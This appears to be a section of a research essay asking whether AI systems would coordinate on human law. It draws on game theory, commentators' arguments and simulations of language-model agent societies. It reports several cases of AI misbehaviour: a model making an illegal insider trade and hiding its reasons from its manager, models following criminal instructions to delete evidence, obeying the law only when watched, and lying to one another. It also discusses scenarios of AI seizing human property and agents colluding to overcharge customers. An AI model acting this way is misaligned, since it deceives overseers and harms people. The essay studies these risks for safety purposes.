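Cheating is profitable for a seller unless buyers who lost nothing also join the boycott. But buyers may disagree about whether a late delivery or a different grade of cloth counts as cheating, so they need a public standard of wrongful conduct, such as English common law or the rulings of a merchants' guild. An uninjured buyer then has a reason to join, because if it stays out, the others will conclude that it no longer finds the standard worth enforcing, and it will lose the standard's protection.

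The standard need not fit either buyer perfectly. Let V be the value of a proper delivery, P the price, q the chance in each round that the seller has an opportunity to cheat a given buyer, and δ the weight a buyer gives to the next round. If r is the share of what a buyer regards as wrongs that the standard also treats as wrongs, the second buyer gains by joining when:

r ≥ ((1 − δ) / δ) × ((1 − q)V − P) / (qV)

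If V = 20, P = 10, q = 0.2 and δ = 0.9, r must be at least one-sixth. The buyer who starts the boycott loses more and needs an r of about 0.35, even if the other buyer is certain to follow. This supports the argument about AI, because patient systems could find human law worth enforcing even though people wrote it for people.

Hadfield and Weingast deliberately leave out how the group picks one standard. Their model shows what AI systems could gain from sharing a set of laws, and Schelling's idea suggests that they might pick a well-known set, but neither predicts that they would pick human law.

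### How writers have applied this to AI

The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of the case in his 2009 blog post *Prefer Law to Values*. He compared humans in a future with highly capable robots to retirees choosing a country to live in, who care less about the inhabitants' values than about whether they respect property. He wrote that humans could prosper if robots kept the peace among themselves with the same law they used with humans, but he did not claim that robots would do this.

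In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that humans and AI systems each currently have reason to disable the other first, and that giving AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damage would make lasting trade worth more than conflict. This would turn the situation into a stag hunt, a game in which peace and mutual attack are both equilibria.

Law might still matter there because peace can depend on each side's confidence in the other. Suppose each side values lasting peace at 4, attacking a peaceful opponent at 3, mutual attack at 2 and being attacked while peaceful at 0. A side then does better by staying peaceful only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Salib and Goldstein suggest that granting the rights could provide some of that confidence by signalling that humans intend to cooperate.

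Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, comes closest to making the full argument. He calls secure property "a focal point in a coordination game" and asks why the other 49 US states do not seize Alaska's roughly $1 trillion of wealth. He answers that they could change the law and win a war, but every state would then fear that it was next, and people would have less reason to work and invest. He thinks AI systems that join the economy while they still need people would face the same fear once they no longer need them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel adds in *Give AIs a stake in the future* that an AI system that left to build its own civilisation would fall behind those that leased factories and power from humans.

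For human law to become the common rule and keep people safe, five things have to be true:

1. AI systems share a prior in favour of human law.
2. That prior is enough to bring them to the same rule.
3. They keep to the rule when breaking it would pay.
4. The rule protects humans as well as AI systems.
5. The behaviour of agents in simulations carries over to deployed and more capable systems.

### Knowing the law and preferring it

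Language models share some preferences before they interact. Groups that could choose any letter settled on A, and most of Bin Tareaf's groups still agreed on a name after he shuffled their lists. The laws at Rehm's lake are more relevant, since the agents wrote them themselves and most resemble laws that human towns already have.

But the norms in Gupta and colleagues' simulated fishery clustered by developer, so systems from competing companies may have less in common than copies of one model.

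An AI system may also know the law without being inclined to use it. A model may correctly predict how a court would rule on a broken contract and still not treat the ruling as a reason to pay. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction, calling for evaluations that go beyond legal tasks and assess whether AI systems uphold legal rules. For the law to serve as a focal point, each system must also expect the others to act on it. The obvious test would be to offer agents a choice between human law and an equally complete code written for machines, but none of the simulations covered so far did this.

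### Which human law?

AI systems may struggle to coordinate on human law because it differs between jurisdictions, and the different versions conflict. Grand Central works as a meeting place partly because New York has only one. Suppose an agent owned by a Texan company sells faulty data to an agent owned by a French one. Both know the laws of Texas and France, and each knows that the other does, but that doesn't tell them which to apply. Human companies usually choose the governing law in their contract. AI systems could do that too, but they would then be coordinating by negotiation rather than through shared knowledge of the law alone.

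The parties may also have conflicting interests. Agents in the naming game have no stake in which letter wins, but a rule about faulty data leaves either the buyer or the seller poorer. In Rehm's simulation of a failing lake, five copies of one model shared as much background as any agents could, yet they usually rejected laws that would exile a named agent. Agents with a shared prior may agree that they need a rule for dismissals but disagree about who should be dismissed.

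Agents could instead learn which rules the others treat as binding. *Normative Modules* (2024) builds Hadfield and Weingast's idea into language-model agents, and a newcomer must work out which institution in its group has authority. This seems a more realistic route to a shared law than pure reasoning about what stands out. Human law would also have an advantage, because courts and companies already act on it. But the outcome would then depend on which institution was established first. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns that norms that spread this way can become entrenched and shut out agents that don't conform.

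AI systems may not all coordinate on a single set of rules. In *Societal and Technological Progress as Sewing an Ever-Growing, Ever-Changing, Patchy, and Polychrome Quilt* (2025), Joel Leibo and colleagues reject the assumption that rational agents would eventually converge on one set of values. They favour many communities, each with its own norms, and ways of managing the disagreements between them. On that view, AI systems might follow human contract law in one market and quite different rules in another.

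### Obedience when it costs something

Language models can break the law under fairly ordinary pressure. In a 2024 experiment, GPT-4 ran a trading account, made an illegal insider trade when its manager pressed for results, and then hid its reasons from the manager. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) starts from this experiment and reports that certain signals from an institution can lead an agent to weigh the pros and cons of breaking a rule instead of flatly refusing.

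*I must delete the evidence* (2026) instructed 16 models to protect a company's profits in a scenario involving fraud and violence. Twelve followed criminal instructions in at least half of the experiments, and seven did so systematically. Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 resisted. The researchers set out to elicit crime and developed the scenario on one of the models, so these rates don't show how often such systems would break the law at work. The models were also obeying an employer rather than breaking a rule for their own benefit, but a system that puts its employer's orders above the law would still be an unreliable partner for other systems.

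*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) also raises the worry that an AI system may comply with the law only while it thinks someone is watching. This would weaken the focal-point argument less than it might seem, because the seller in Hadfield and Weingast's model has no respect for the law either. It delivers properly only because both buyers can see what it does and will punish it if it cheats. A society of such systems could be law-abiding if they could observe one another and were willing to punish violations.

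Willingness to punish may be the bigger difficulty. Most of the models in *Corrupted by Reasoning* punished much less than people do, and where Bin Tareaf's models did punish, contributions often fell. Language models may refuse to trade more readily than they pay to fine others, but the games did not include the kind of boycott the theoretical model requires.

Some evidence points the other way. Villagers in *Project Sid* paid a 20 per cent tax even though there was no penalty for keeping the money, and a note about due process made Rehm's voters much less willing to remove a peer. Both results suggest that models respect a rule when it is in the prompt. It would be a harder test if they had to infer the rule from their expectations of other systems and following it left them worse off.

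### Whether the law would cover people

In Hadfield and Weingast's model, a common law can also leave people out. Suppose a third buyer arrives but two boycotters are still enough to deter the seller. The law can then deter the seller without protecting the third buyer. Their example is a law that treats a delivery as wrongful if the victim belongs to the elite but not if the victim is a peasant. Similarly, if AI systems can discipline one another without human help, their common law need not protect humans.

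AI systems also could not adopt existing law unchanged. As Salib and Goldstein point out, it treats them as property, so they cannot own anything or make enforceable contracts. To use it among themselves, they would first have to change who counts as a party. Systems that can add themselves as parties could also remove humans, and "use human law, but only for AI systems" is almost as simple a rule as "use human law".

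The online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* objects, in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, that two AI systems could respect each other's belongings without agreeing that most of the Earth belongs to humans. It argues that neither would distrust the other for taking human property, just as nobody thinks a farmer is a thief for collecting eggs from his hens.

In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi argues that AI systems would not form a single class. In his example, weak, medium and strong systems each have savings. If the medium and strong systems seized human property on the ground that humans no longer do useful work, the weak systems would expect to lose their own property once better systems replaced them. All but the newest systems would then want a rule that protects the property of those who are no longer productive.

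The host, Daniel Filan, objected that the systems could exclude only parties that did no useful work. Assadi answered that even useful systems may one day become obsolete, and that if upgrades could prevent this, humans might be upgraded as well. Filan thought it plausible that machines could be modified in ways that humans could not. The dispute depends on whether an AI system would see the seizure of human property as a precedent for how it might be treated itself. Assadi is right that the systems could fear this precedent without feeling affection for humans, but they would fear it only if they expected to become obsolete and had no narrower rule that would protect them.

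Salib and Goldstein offer a different reason to include people: trade with them may stay profitable. Even an AI system that does every job better than a human might hire humans to maintain its servers so that it can use its scarce computing power for something more valuable. This argument works if computer chips are the main limit on what the system can do. If energy is the main limit, humans compete with the system for energy, and it would do better to let them starve.

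The simulations provide very little evidence about any of this because most contain no humans as parties. The agents at the lake are copies or near equals that can all vote. The peasants in SovSim are weaker than their king, but they are language models too, and they do useful work. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a 2020 research agenda, called for a better understanding of how mixed groups of humans and machines devise and enforce norms.

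A first test would add members to Rehm's lake who own savings but cannot fish, vote or punish anyone. The agents would know that these members are human. If the agents taxed away the humans' savings but left those of equally idle agents alone, that would be evidence against Assadi's account. If they protected both, the next step would be to make the humans' savings large enough to tempt the agents.

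### Code, protocols and identical copies

More capable systems may not need law to trust one another. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that they could inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves so that others can verify their honesty, or jointly build a third system to represent them both. Humans could not safely join such deals because they could not tell a trustworthy design from a fraudulent one.

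Simple programs can already cooperate without law or reputation. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma can each submit a program that reads the other program's code, cooperates if that code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. Neither player gains by submitting a different program, because the other player's program would then defect.

Assadi doubts that this extends to neural networks, whose workings are opaque even to themselves. One side might plant a hidden weakness in a jointly built enforcer, which he calls a treaty bot. His scepticism fits today's systems, but it depends on how well AI systems will be able to inspect one another, which the simulations cannot settle.

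Identical weights offer an easier way to coordinate, since a copy can predict what another copy will do by considering what it would do itself. Salib and Goldstein oppose giving AI systems a right to reproduce, partly because large numbers of cooperating copies could remove the incentives that keep AI systems at peace with humans. But the simulations suggest that copies don't automatically act as a single agent. In the Claude town, residents running the same model lied to each other about their savings, and copies of Qwen 3.5 Flash at Rehm's lake cooperated worse when they reasoned for longer. Copies with different memories and separate accounts can have conflicting interests.

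Technical protocols are the most conventional alternative to human law, and companies are already building them. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) lists Google's A2A protocol for communication between agents, the Model Context Protocol for access to tools and data, and x402 for small payments. These standards specify how agents find, address and pay one another. They don't determine who owns what or who must pay for faulty goods, but a payment protocol can hold money until a delivery arrives, which removes one reason to sue. AI systems could come to rely on many such arrangements and use human law only for what remains.

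Successful coordination among AI systems isn't necessarily good for people. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Lewis Hammond and colleagues distinguish failures to coordinate from conflict and from collusion, in which AI systems cooperate when they shouldn't. For example, two pricing agents could coordinate successfully to overcharge their customers.

### From simulated villages to deployed systems

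Human law has an advantage among deployed agents that it lacks among most simulated ones, at least for now, because it already binds the deployed agents' owners. A company whose agent breaks a contract can be sued, so it has reason to build an agent that keeps contracts, even if the agent does not reason about focal points. Agents in most of the simulations are not accountable to anyone outside the game.

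This protection weakens as systems become harder to supervise, and the case for their coordinating on human law would then have to rest on the focal-point argument. The simulations' results may not hold at that stage, because behaviour has already shifted with modest gains in ability. Extended reasoning made Rehm's groups much more willing to pass exile laws, and only the reasoning model in SILICA adapted fully to the altered ultimatum game. Models that reason better may follow inherited rules less closely where those rules no longer serve them. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naïve to assume that the legal order will adapt itself to superintelligence.

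### When designers bring the human forms

AI systems could also end up with human institutions because people built them in. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes an economy of up to 1,000 agents with a separation of powers. The agents act as the legislature, debating and voting on rules that take effect as smart contracts, which are programs that run on a public blockchain. Ordinary software carries out the work within those contracts, and humans act as judges. The system can trace every agent to a human owner, who receives its rewards and bears its penalties.

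In AgentCity, only humans can change the foundational contracts, which contain the constitution. Humans also set the quorum for votes and the weight of each agent's reputation. Agents decide budgets, deadlines and standards for particular tasks. The system provides clerks, including a Registrar, a Speaker and a Codifier. If the agents pass sensible laws, that will be evidence about how they use a legislature, but the legislature came from human political thought.

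Ruan's own proposal borrows from the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who held that every lasting society must secure resources, pursue collective goals, hold its members together and preserve its values. Ruan divides each function into four to get sixteen institutions, divides those again into 64 items, and finds that the network of OpenClaw agents has at most 19 per cent of them. He describes the scheme as a design specification and accepts that agents may treat its institutions as obstacles to get around. OpenClaw therefore lacks most of what Parsons thought human societies need, but agents that don't age, raise children or retire may need something else.

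This kind of borrowing is older than language models. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) notes that researchers had turned Ostrom's design principles into formal rules for software agents by 2012. It also distinguishes detecting and punishing violations from making them impossible, which software can do far more often than human law.

That choice matters for the people these systems are meant to protect. In AgentCity, humans keep their role because agents cannot edit the foundational contracts, not because the agents agreed to it. This arrangement could work as long as the agents have to use that blockchain. If they could move their business to another one, they would have to decide for themselves whether to keep the human judges.
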